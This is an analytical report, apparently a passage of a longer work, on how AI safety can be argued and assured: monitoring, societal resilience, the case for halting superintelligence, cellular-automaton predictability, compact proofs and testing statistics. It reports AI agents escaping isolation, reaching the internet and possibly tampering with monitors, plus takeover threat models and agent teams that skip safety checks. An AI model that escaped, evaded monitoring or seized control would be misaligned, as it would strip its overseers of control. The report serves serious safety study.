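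Several layers are better than one, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. If each of four layers missed one dangerous action in ten, and their failures were independent, only one action in 10,000 would get past all four. With a capable model, the failures may not be independent. The hacking skill that gets an agent out of its isolated environment could also help it tamper with the monitoring, and a model whose alignment has failed may have a reason to attempt both. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that isolation alone could not contain its strongest models.

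The 35 seconds also start late. They run from the decision to intervene, and someone has to notice a problem before anyone can decide anything. (In September 2026 it took OpenAI far longer than that to stop an agent that had reached the internet, even though its monitors had raised the alarm.)

### Resilience outside the company

A company can't monitor everyone else's models, however well it monitors its own, which is one reason to build resilience into society as a whole. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that go beyond aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands. They favour a broad portfolio of such defences, and argue that resilience is the most neglected part and "must become central".

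Banking shows why this could work. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to imitate a company director's voice and phones the bank to ask for an urgent transfer. A bank that always calls back on a number it already holds is protected without having to understand the model that produced the voice. This is true of any model, including one whose developer never wrote a safety case.

Resilience of this kind takes time to build, and Kapoor and colleagues hold that people and organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities improve, so defences might arrive too late. They could reply that the same slowness delays the harm, because organisations also take a long time to adopt AI for important work. But adoption may not be slow everywhere. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption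 is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. If a power company automates its control room in a year but takes five years to train staff to run the grid without AI, it will be less resilient for the four years in between.

### Does monitoring replace the earlier argument?

The view that assurance should rest on monitoring and resilience has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, monitoring supports an argument that the developer makes before deployment, while in the strong form it replaces that argument.

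Most specialists hold the weak form. Habli and colleagues include monitoring in the safety case as a way to control risk, along with backup systems and human oversight. Burton and McDermid want a safety case before the first car goes on sale, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. Kapoor and colleagues count resilience as one defence among several. Wildavsky comes closest to the strong form, since he thought learning from error was usually better than prevention, but he made an exception for large-scale harm. Burton and McDermid also lean towards it on one point, when they write that in-use regulation avoids the problems of evaluating the remaining risk before deployment.

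The strong form of this view is tempting for a system too complex to model, because it may seem pointless to delay deployment for an argument nobody can complete. Some of the evidence, such as how employees behave after a year, also doesn't exist until people use the system. AI developers can also correct mistakes unusually quickly, because one update can fix every copy of a model.

But deploying first and correcting later is only reasonable if the failures will be visible and survivable, and somebody has to argue for this before deployment. Take the agent that can pay no more than £100 at a time, and suppose that the same small program also limits it to one payment a second and that the company works to OpenAI's times. The monitoring system then has up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after flagging a problem, staff have up to 30 more to decide whether it is real, and halting the agent takes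 35 seconds. The agent could make at most 3,635 payments in that time, so the company could lose at most £363,500, of which only £3,500 would be lost during the halt itself.

A company that can afford the loss has a good argument that the failure is survivable, without having had to predict what the agent will do. But the calculation starts when the monitoring system flags a problem. If the agent pays forged invoices that look like real ones, the system may flag nothing, and the loss can grow by £360,000 an hour until an accountant notices. The company therefore needs evidence, at least some of it gathered beforehand, that the monitoring would detect such payments. It could get this by sending the agent forged invoices in a trial. OpenAI does something similar when it tests how easy a model is to monitor before release, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat as it reasons is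 easier to catch.

Some failures are impossible to recover from, however quickly someone detects them. If a model gives a terrorist workable instructions for making a pathogen, halting the model a second later will not take the instructions back. For harms like this, the developer has to rely on prevention and needs an argument, made in advance, that it will work.

The strong form therefore turns into the weak one. A developer who relies on monitoring still needs a safety case, but its top claim can be more modest: that people will detect failures before they do unacceptable harm, and will be able to stop them and recover. This is often much easier to support than a claim that the system will not fail. For the payment agent, two limits and a trial with forged invoices may be nearly enough. But nobody can put a comparable figure on the worst loss from an agent that has internet access and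 the skills to break into other companies' computers. If a developer can't argue that the first serious failure would be survivable, they can't count on learning from it.

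## The view that a system whose safety cannot be shown should not be built

A company can recover from a forged invoice that its payment agent missed, and then improve the agent. Nobody could do either after a failure that killed everyone, so some people conclude that developers should not build a system capable of such a failure until they can show that it is safe. The best-known defence of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost every mental task.

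### The argument for restraint

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures of a sufficiently capable AI system would be irreversible.
2. Nobody can show in advance that the system is safe from these failures.
3. Nobody can learn from such a failure and then fix the system, because the first one is final.
4. People who want to build the system have to show that it is safe. Other people do not have to show that it is dangerous.
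5. Therefore, nobody should build the system until someone can show that it is safe.

The irreversible failure Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind is human extinction. They expect a superintelligence to cause it without hating people. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of their book, explains that they expect the system to want something alien to us and that they don't think keeping humans alive will be the most efficient way to get it.

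They think nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe because developers train AI systems instead of designing them, and can't inspect the goals that training produces. An experiment with the video game CoinRun illustrates the problem. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Barrett and colleagues list this experiment among the evidence for the book's argument, but note that experts disagree about whether the result extends to language models.

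Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the second premise on more general grounds. He argues that people cannot reliably predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, because anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart. He also argues that nobody can fully verify such a system, because every verifier may contain errors and so needs another verifier to check it.

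Neither point establishes the premise. A safety case doesn't have to predict specific actions if it can rule out harmful ones, and the problem of checking the checker applies equally to simpler devices such as infusion pumps. Yampolskiy's argument about verifiers rules out only certainty, which regulators don't require. If "show" means "establish with high confidence", the premise is more plausible as a claim about developers' current methods than about what is possible.

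The third premise matters because engineers usually learn from failure, as Britain's nuclear industry did after the Windscale fire, but they can learn from a disaster only if somebody survives it.

The fourth premise is a moral claim about who should bear the burden of proof, so no experiment could confirm it. It is a familiar rule for nuclear plants and new drugs. One reason to extend it to superintelligence is that the builders would get much of the profit, while everyone would bear the risk, including people who never agreed to it.

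According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The argument for restraint requires only that nobody has shown the opposite, so someone who finds their view overconfident can still accept the argument.

### A ban, a halt or a slower pace

"Restraint" could refer to at least three policies. A permanent ban would prevent anyone from ever building the system. A conditional halt would last until someone meets a stated condition, such as showing that the system is safe. A slowdown would let developers keep building, but they would reach each level of capability later.

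The argument above supports a conditional halt. If the condition for lifting it were verification, and Yampolskiy were right that nobody could ever verify an advanced system, the halt would amount to a permanent ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares have drafted an international treaty that would ban every country from developing superintelligence. It would also ban work that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows how much further progress would be enough. The treaty's main article gives no end date. But their central warning is about superintelligence built with current techniques, so the ban could perhaps be lifted if much better techniques appeared. Yudkowsky has not been hopeful that they will. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes his 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which called it obvious that humanity "isn't going to solve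 the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The aim is to keep dangerous systems from being built until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. Lifland argues that if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race.

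Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares put the burden of proof on the other side, and would halt development until someone shows that safe superintelligence is possible.

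Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. His last principle is closer to a conditional halt, though it would stop particular models and not the whole field. Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* as a law that would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching gains in safety and security.

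A slower pace may not gain much time. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a 60–90 day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay such AI by about two weeks if kept up throughout. Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they show that delaying one activity can delay the danger by much less.

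Whether a short delay is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published in November 2026, proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This requirement applies the fourth premise of the argument for restraint to one threshold at a time, and it would produce a conditional halt whenever a developer failed to meet it.

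OpenAI also argues for limits by warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, since a limit without a number doesn't yet forbid anything. OpenAI does suggest, however, that the first threshold should depend on whether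 people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model predicts the next word fragment as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is convenient because developers can compare models on the same text. But giving a model a new tool can make it more dangerous without changing its perplexity, so a limit on perplexity alone would not account for the added danger.

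### Uncertainty in both directions

If nobody can confidently predict what a complex system will do, nobody can be confident that it will cause a disaster either. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to know that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. However, the beginner knows that the program is designed to win and can look up thousands of earlier games. There are no earlier superintelligences to study, and people disagree about what one would try to do.

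A better reply in defense of restraint is that uncertainty about an irreversible loss is itself a reason to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more later.

For example, suppose a system would bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't, and the chance of disaster is 5%. Building it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. Now suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the benefits to 80 but reveal whether the system is safe. The builders would go ahead only if it were safe, so the expected value of waiting would be 0.95 × 80, or 76, which makes waiting the better choice even though the system is probably safe.

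If the ten years revealed nothing and the builders went ahead anyway, the expected value would be only 26, and they should have built at once. So the case for a temporary wait depends on learning something during it, for instance from research on how to inspect a model's goals. But if the loss is greater than 1,900, building without knowing whether the system is safe has a negative expected value and is worse than never building. Most people would consider the loss from human extinction to be well over 19 times as large as the benefits of a new technology.

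The 5% is invented, and there may be no reliable figure to replace it for a system too complex to model. Holders of the view can't just respond that any chance of extinction is too high, because people can imagine almost any new technology ending the world. They need specific reasons to take this danger more seriously than others, so they do have to predict something about superintelligence. But they only have to show that disaster is a credible possibility, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it is certain.

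### The costs of waiting

Waiting can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people whom AI could have saved would die during a ten-year halt. Those deaths would also be irreversible, but unlike extinction, they would leave humanity able to end the halt.

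Amodei's other concern is that not building AI would hand it to authoritarian governments. According to Parekh, he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A long halt in the United States alone could therefore leave the decision whether to build to others who might be less careful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and steal. Both effects are plausible, and nobody knows which is larger.

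A halt might also increase the danger later. If computers kept getting cheaper during it, a country that broke it could make years of progress in months, leaving less time to notice problems. On the other hand, safety researchers might have used the time well. Forecasting the effects of a halt means predicting how governments, companies and researchers would react to one another over many years. Together they also form a complex system, so people who distrust models of AI should be equally wary of claims to know what a halt would do.

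### The argument as a safety case in reverse

Barrett and colleagues applied their method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They stated its top claim as "building superintelligence with current techniques causes a civilisational catastrophe" and divided this into four supporting claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, the result will not be aligned with human survival, it will be able to overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final, with no usable warning.

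All four have to be true for the top claim to follow. Someone who is 80% confident in each should be about 41% confident in all of them together, if the four are independent. That is far too little to establish that everyone would die. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the argument can also serve as a defeater for the claim that advanced AI will be safe enough. No regulator would accept a safety case with a 41% chance of catastrophe. So showing that the book has not proved its title does not answer the argument for restraint.

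Besides accepting this defeater, a government would have to believe that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it should sign now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for these two claims far less fully. They also note that the book's framing of the decision omits possibilities such as catastrophes caused by people misusing less capable AI, action by a single country, and new training methods that might produce safer systems.

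They treat the decision as reversible, since countries could withdraw from the treaty or sign it later. This makes the options look more alike than they are, because if the book is right, countries could not sign later once somebody had built a superintelligence.

Another difficulty is that the evidence for the book's claims consists mostly of analogies, history and theory, because superintelligence has no predecessors. Authorities regularly license reactors and aircraft that don't exist yet, but they can rely on earlier designs, component tests and mature theory. Barrett and colleagues think reviewers could judge only the quality of the book's reasoning, because they would have no experience to check it against. They suspect that nobody could answer every serious defeater to the book's argument. But anyone writing a safety case for superintelligence would have the same shortage of evidence.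 If neither side can complete its case, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

They found that when people can't understand a highly advanced AI system, knowing this can help them decide what to do about it. In their method, a decision maker lists what she doesn't understand and records whether her decision depends on each gap. She can ignore the gaps that don't affect her decision. For each of the others, she has to close the gap, rely on someone whose understanding she has good reason to trust, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. They did not have time to draw up such a list for the book's argument, but they expect that relying on experts would be harder to justify there, because nobody has experience with a superintelligence yet.

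When a government or regulator delays a decision because it doesn't understand a technology, the effect depends on whether developers need permission to proceed. A British nuclear operator can't run a reactor without a licence, so if the regulator doesn't understand the design well enough to approve it, the reactor stays off. Where AI developers need no such permission, they can keep building during the delay.

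## Whether safety can be predicted when detailed behaviour cannot

A regulator who waits until people understand an AI system may be waiting for more than the decision requires. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, but people who hold the four views disagree about whether anything similar is possible for advanced AI. If unpredictable details make every broad feature unpredictable too, developers can't support even a limited claim about a complex system. Otherwise, they only have to predict the features that matter for safety.

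### Ignoring the details on purpose

Wolfram suspected that many of his patterns of black and white squares are computationally irreducible. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for predictable features in the patterns and published their results in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

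Like rule 30, each rule has eight entries, one for each colouring of the three squares above, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a rule's number in binary lists its eight entries:

| Three squares above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New square, rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New square, rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
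| New square, rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided each row into blocks of equal length, gave every block a label, and kept only the labels. They then looked for a new rule that predicts the labels. With blocks of three, running the old rule for three steps and then labelling the blocks must always give the same result as labelling them first and running the new rule for one step. This works only if swapping a block for another with the same label never changes later labels, even if it changes later squares.

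They found a coarse-graining of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. Some of the 240 were already simple, and the new rule is not always easier to predict than the old one. But some rules that produce apparently random patterns have very predictable labels.

### How rule 146 becomes rule 128

Rule 146 is one of these. Take blocks of three squares, and label a block black if all three are black and white otherwise.

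Suppose three neighbouring squares in a new row are all black. They depend on five squares in the row above. The middle three must be 001, 100 or 111, because rule 146 gives black only for these. If they are 001, the right-hand new square comes from 010 or 011, and both give white. If they are 100, the left-hand new square comes from 010 or 110, which also give white. So the middle three must be 111. The two outer squares must also be black, because 011 and 110 give white.

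Three black squares in a row can therefore come only from five black squares. For the same reason, those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. In the other direction, nine black squares always produce seven, then five, then three.

A block and its two neighbours contain nine squares, so after three steps a block is all black exactly when it and both neighbours were all black at the start. This is rule 128 applied to blocks instead of squares. Rule 128 is easy to predict because a black region loses one square from each end at every step. If a pattern under rule 146 begins with an isolated stretch of 30 black blocks, we know the stretch will be gone after 45 steps without having to draw them.

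Cilliers argues that a small omission can have a large effect, but even a large effect on the details can leave the feature someone wants to predict unchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few squares at the start of a rule 146 pattern and found that the differences spread without limit. But if the change leaves the starting labels the same, all later labels stay the same too.

### Something rule 110 never does

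Safety claims are often claims that a system will never do a particular thing. The closest example here is rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) points out that for systems this powerful, there is in general no way to know whether a given starting row will ever lead to a given pattern.

Yet rule 110 never generates the pattern 01010. Israeli and Goldenfeld mention this without proving it, but the proof is short. Suppose a new row did contain 01010. Those five squares depend on seven squares in the row above, which we can call a to g. The middle square of the five is 0 and comes from c, d and e, so according to the table, c, d and e must be 111, 100 or 000.

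- **If c, d and e are 111**, look to the left. The second new square is 1 and comes from b11, so b must be 0, because 111 gives 0. The first new square then comes from a01. Both 001 and 101 give 1, but the first new square is supposed to be 0.
- **If they are 100**, look to the right. The fourth new square is 1 and comes from 00f, so f must be 1, because 000 gives 0. The fifth new square then comes from 01g. Both 010 and 011 give 1, but the fifth new square is supposed to be 0.
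- **If they are 000**, d and e are again both 0, so the right-hand side fails in the same way.

Therefore no row can produce 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. If 01010 were the only harmful pattern, rule 110 would be provably safe from the second row onwards, even though it is irreducible. The proof covers every starting row, including one chosen by an enemy. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem and its relatives, which allow proofs about particular cases.

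### How far the example goes

The proof for 01010 depended on which pattern we called dangerous. If the dangerous pattern were 11111, there would be no such proof, because the squares 1101101 turn into 11111 in one step. To learn whether 11111 will appear from a particular starting row, we might have to run the system and watch.

Impossible patterns are common. When Israeli and Goldenfeld sampled thousands of rules with more colours, the share with at least one impossible pattern approached 100% as the blocks got longer. But a developer needs the *harmful* pattern to be impossible, and these results don't show that this is likely.

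Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that the rule 110 example might look trivial, since many systems have some state they can't return to. They offer a better example, a 14-colour system that can also carry out any computation, and found labels for it that track three kinds of lasting structure. Other simplifications achieve very little. For example, one description of rule 110 uses 63 labels for the 64 possible blocks of six squares.

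Israeli and Goldenfeld found no simplification for 16 rules, including rule 30, which produces Wolfram's unpredictable middle column. They did not know whether this was because of a fundamental property of the rules or because their computers were too slow. There are 2^128 ways to assign two labels to blocks of seven squares, too many to try one at a time. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) found a way to discard huge numbers of bad labellings at once, which let them search all the possibilities on a laptop. They still found no simplification for the same 16 rules, but neither team could prove that none exists with longer blocks.

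For these 16 rules, a proof like the one for 01010 is impossible. *Orbits of Bernoulli Measures in Cellular Automata* (2020) lists rule 30 and the others, up to mirror images and swapped colours, among the rules for which every pattern has exactly four possible predecessors, so any pattern can appear in any row, given the right starting row. Someone could guarantee that a pattern will never appear only by restricting the starting row, much as a developer might restrict how people use a model.

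A broad feature of a system can still be unpredictable. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) considers infinite grids of tiny magnets, each pointing one of two ways. The proportion pointing one way is about as broad a feature as a grid can have, but the paper proves that no algorithm can work it out for every such grid. The proof uses grids that carry out a computation, with added blocks that magnify its result until it dominates the whole grid.

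Real magnets are finite, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it does suggest looking for anything that amplifies a detail into a large effect. Such amplifiers are absent from a tank of gas but common in a company that lets an AI agent run commands on its computers, where one word in a command can determine whether the agent archives the company's records or deletes them.

### Is harm the right kind of feature?

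Anyone can check for 01010 by looking at five squares. Some harms can be checked in a similar way. For example, a program can detect that a payment is above £100 without using any other information about it. But a £90 payment looks the same whether the invoice behind it is real or forged, and instructions for growing a virus look the same whether they go to a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist. In such cases, no label based only on the system's output can separate the harmful from the harmless.

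A developer could add the context to the description, for instance by having the payment program check each invoice with the supplier. This helps, but it brings back some of the surroundings that Cilliers thought nobody could describe completely. The developer could also predict a cruder label, one that covers all the harmful behaviour even if it covers some harmless behaviour too. For example, a model can refuse to give anyone instructions for growing dangerous viruses, whoever is asking. It would then also refuse the vaccine laboratory, just as a robot arm that allows for people falling has to stop more often.

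Crude labels work less well for harms that could take almost any form. A lie that ruins someone's marriage may consist entirely of ordinary sentences, and a model that refused to write ordinary sentences would be useless.

Average failure rates stop being informative when there is an adversary. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary prompt in a million, so that we should expect about one dangerous answer if people send it a million ordinary prompts. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works and posts it online, everyone who copies it may get the dangerous answer. The proof about 01010 avoids this problem because it holds for even the worst starting row. But it assumes that the squares change only according to the rule. Someone who could repaint a square could make 01010 appear at any time, and an attacker who can alter a model's tools or safeguards could similarly cause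 behaviour that a safety argument had ruled out.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

The best-known regularity in AI, reported by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, is that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. Doubling the number of weights reduced the error by about 5%, provided there was enough training data. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error using models trained with far less computing power. GPT-4's error was therefore predictable even though no one could have predicted the particular sentences it would write.

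Particular abilities have improved much less regularly. Versions of the earlier model GPT-3 with fewer than six billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect this jump, even if they had predicted the average error perfectly.

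A sudden jump in a model's ability to complete a task can come from modest improvement at each step. Suppose breaking into a computer takes ten steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that manages each step 80% of the time will complete the break-in about 11% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 95%, it will complete the break-in about 60% of the time. A developer who had measured the separate steps could have predicted this jump, but would first have had to think of the break-in. The developer could not have worked out which tasks to worry about from the model's average error at predicting text.

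These regularities also come from observation, so they could stop holding for the next model. A safety case that relied on one would need a reason to expect it to continue.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

A proof about a particular network avoids that problem. The simplest proof consists of running the network on every possible input, which is impossible for a large model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding how a network works could make the proof shorter.

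Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs took about 2^47 operations per network and showed that the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then found from the weights that the networks pay far more attention to larger numbers, copy whatever they attend to, and mostly ignore the order. Using some of these findings, they could check far fewer cases and still draw a conclusion about every input.

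The shorter proof took about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95%. Even shorter proofs, of about 2^21 operations, guaranteed 70% at best. Removing one of the tricks based on an understanding of the network lowered that guarantee from 70% to 35%. A better description of the network therefore allows a shorter proof, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

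The main obstacle was how small errors combine. Each simplification of the network introduced a slight error. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts at once without knowing how the errors interact, they had to assume the worst possible combination, which made the guarantee worthless even though the actual error was small. This is close to Cilliers's worry about interacting omissions, but here the omissions weaken the guarantee without making it false, so the developer can see that something is missing.

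Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, which studied small networks that learn to combine two ways of shuffling five objects. Two earlier research groups had given different explanations of such networks, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues' fuller explanation gave a proof three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the others, the explanation may have been incomplete.

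Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate them, using a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. On a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful guarantees within single layers but none for the whole model, because the errors from interactions between features were too large. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a related approach and search automatically for a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole across a range of inputs.

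None of this comes close to proving that a frontier model is safe. The networks are very large, and it is also hard to specify what to prove, because most harms lack an exact definition like that of "the largest of four numbers". A 95% guarantee also leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs on which the network might be wrong, which is inadequate if even one wrong answer could be disastrous.

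### When good agents make a worse team

Some developers have evidence that a model usually behaves well when it works alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this good behaviour often doesn't carry over to teams of agents running on the same model.

In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Sometimes one agent wrote the whole program, and sometimes a manager agent divided the work among eight others, all running on the same model.

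With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. For the two least capable models, the gap was five points or less. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's overall ability nor its gap on one task reliably predicted its gap on another.

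Israeli and Goldenfeld required that things with the same label now also have the same labels as each other later. "Runs on a well-behaved model" does not meet this requirement, because a single agent and a team can share that label and still make very different choices about patients.

Srinivasan and colleagues also found much of what the label leaves out. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients, or fix it if they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap in the news recommender task less well. Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Having the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them helped most reliably. A description that includes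 who is responsible for safety therefore predicts a team's behaviour better than one that covers only the model.

The study used only Anthropic's models, on tasks designed to set safety against other goals, so the size of the gaps may not be typical. The agents in it were trying to cooperate, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness deliberately. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Jones and colleagues, in which adversaries used combinations of individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably alone. If two companies each test only their own model, neither will discover what the two models can do together.

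## What testing can show about behaviour in open-ended deployment

Even a developer who tests the exact system customers will use, including any teams of agents, sees only a sample of what it will do. Defenders of limited claims often have to rely on such samples, while their critics doubt that tests before release reveal much about the years after it. Statistics can settle part of this disagreement, because we can calculate how much a run of tests without failures shows if the tests resemble real use, but it is harder to know whether they resemble it.

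### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each test is an independent, random sample of those uses. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. We can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have given the model less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The highest rate we can't rule out is the one for which

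(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this kind of confidence means only that if the true rate were above the bound, the tests would have come out clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, since that probability also depends on what we had reason to believe before the tests.

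If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The results are therefore compatible with anything from zero to 300,000 failures in a billion uses, and a billion uses is not many for a popular chatbot.

The aviation target of one failure per billion hours is far more demanding. Showing it at 95% confidence takes three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. (The figure of 115,000 years that Bloomfield and Rushby gave is for an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, which is a weaker result.)

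### Why testing alone falls short of the highest targets

In the early 1990s, when engineers were putting software in charge of aircraft and reactors, two papers set out what testing could show about it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if we know nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again, which is the basis for the figure of 115,000 years, but only a 1 in 10 chance of running for another nine times as long. To justify more confidence than this, we would need good reasons to trust the program before testing it.

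Testing also finds faults, and fixing them should make a program more reliable. But the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so each further improvement takes longer. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, although total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse.

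Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other grounds for confidence, but concluded that even all of them together would fall well short of the highest reliability targets. A development team's good record helps less than we might think. If a team has met its reliability target in all ten of its projects, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will do so again is about 11/12. Running several programs by separate teams in parallel also helps, but the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Proofs apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

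One solution is to design the wider system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year. They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. The wait depends heavily on how often the system has to act. If a system received one input a month, and testers could simulate each one in a tenth of a second, testing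 to the same target would take 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this helped little in practice, because flight controls handle at least ten inputs a second.

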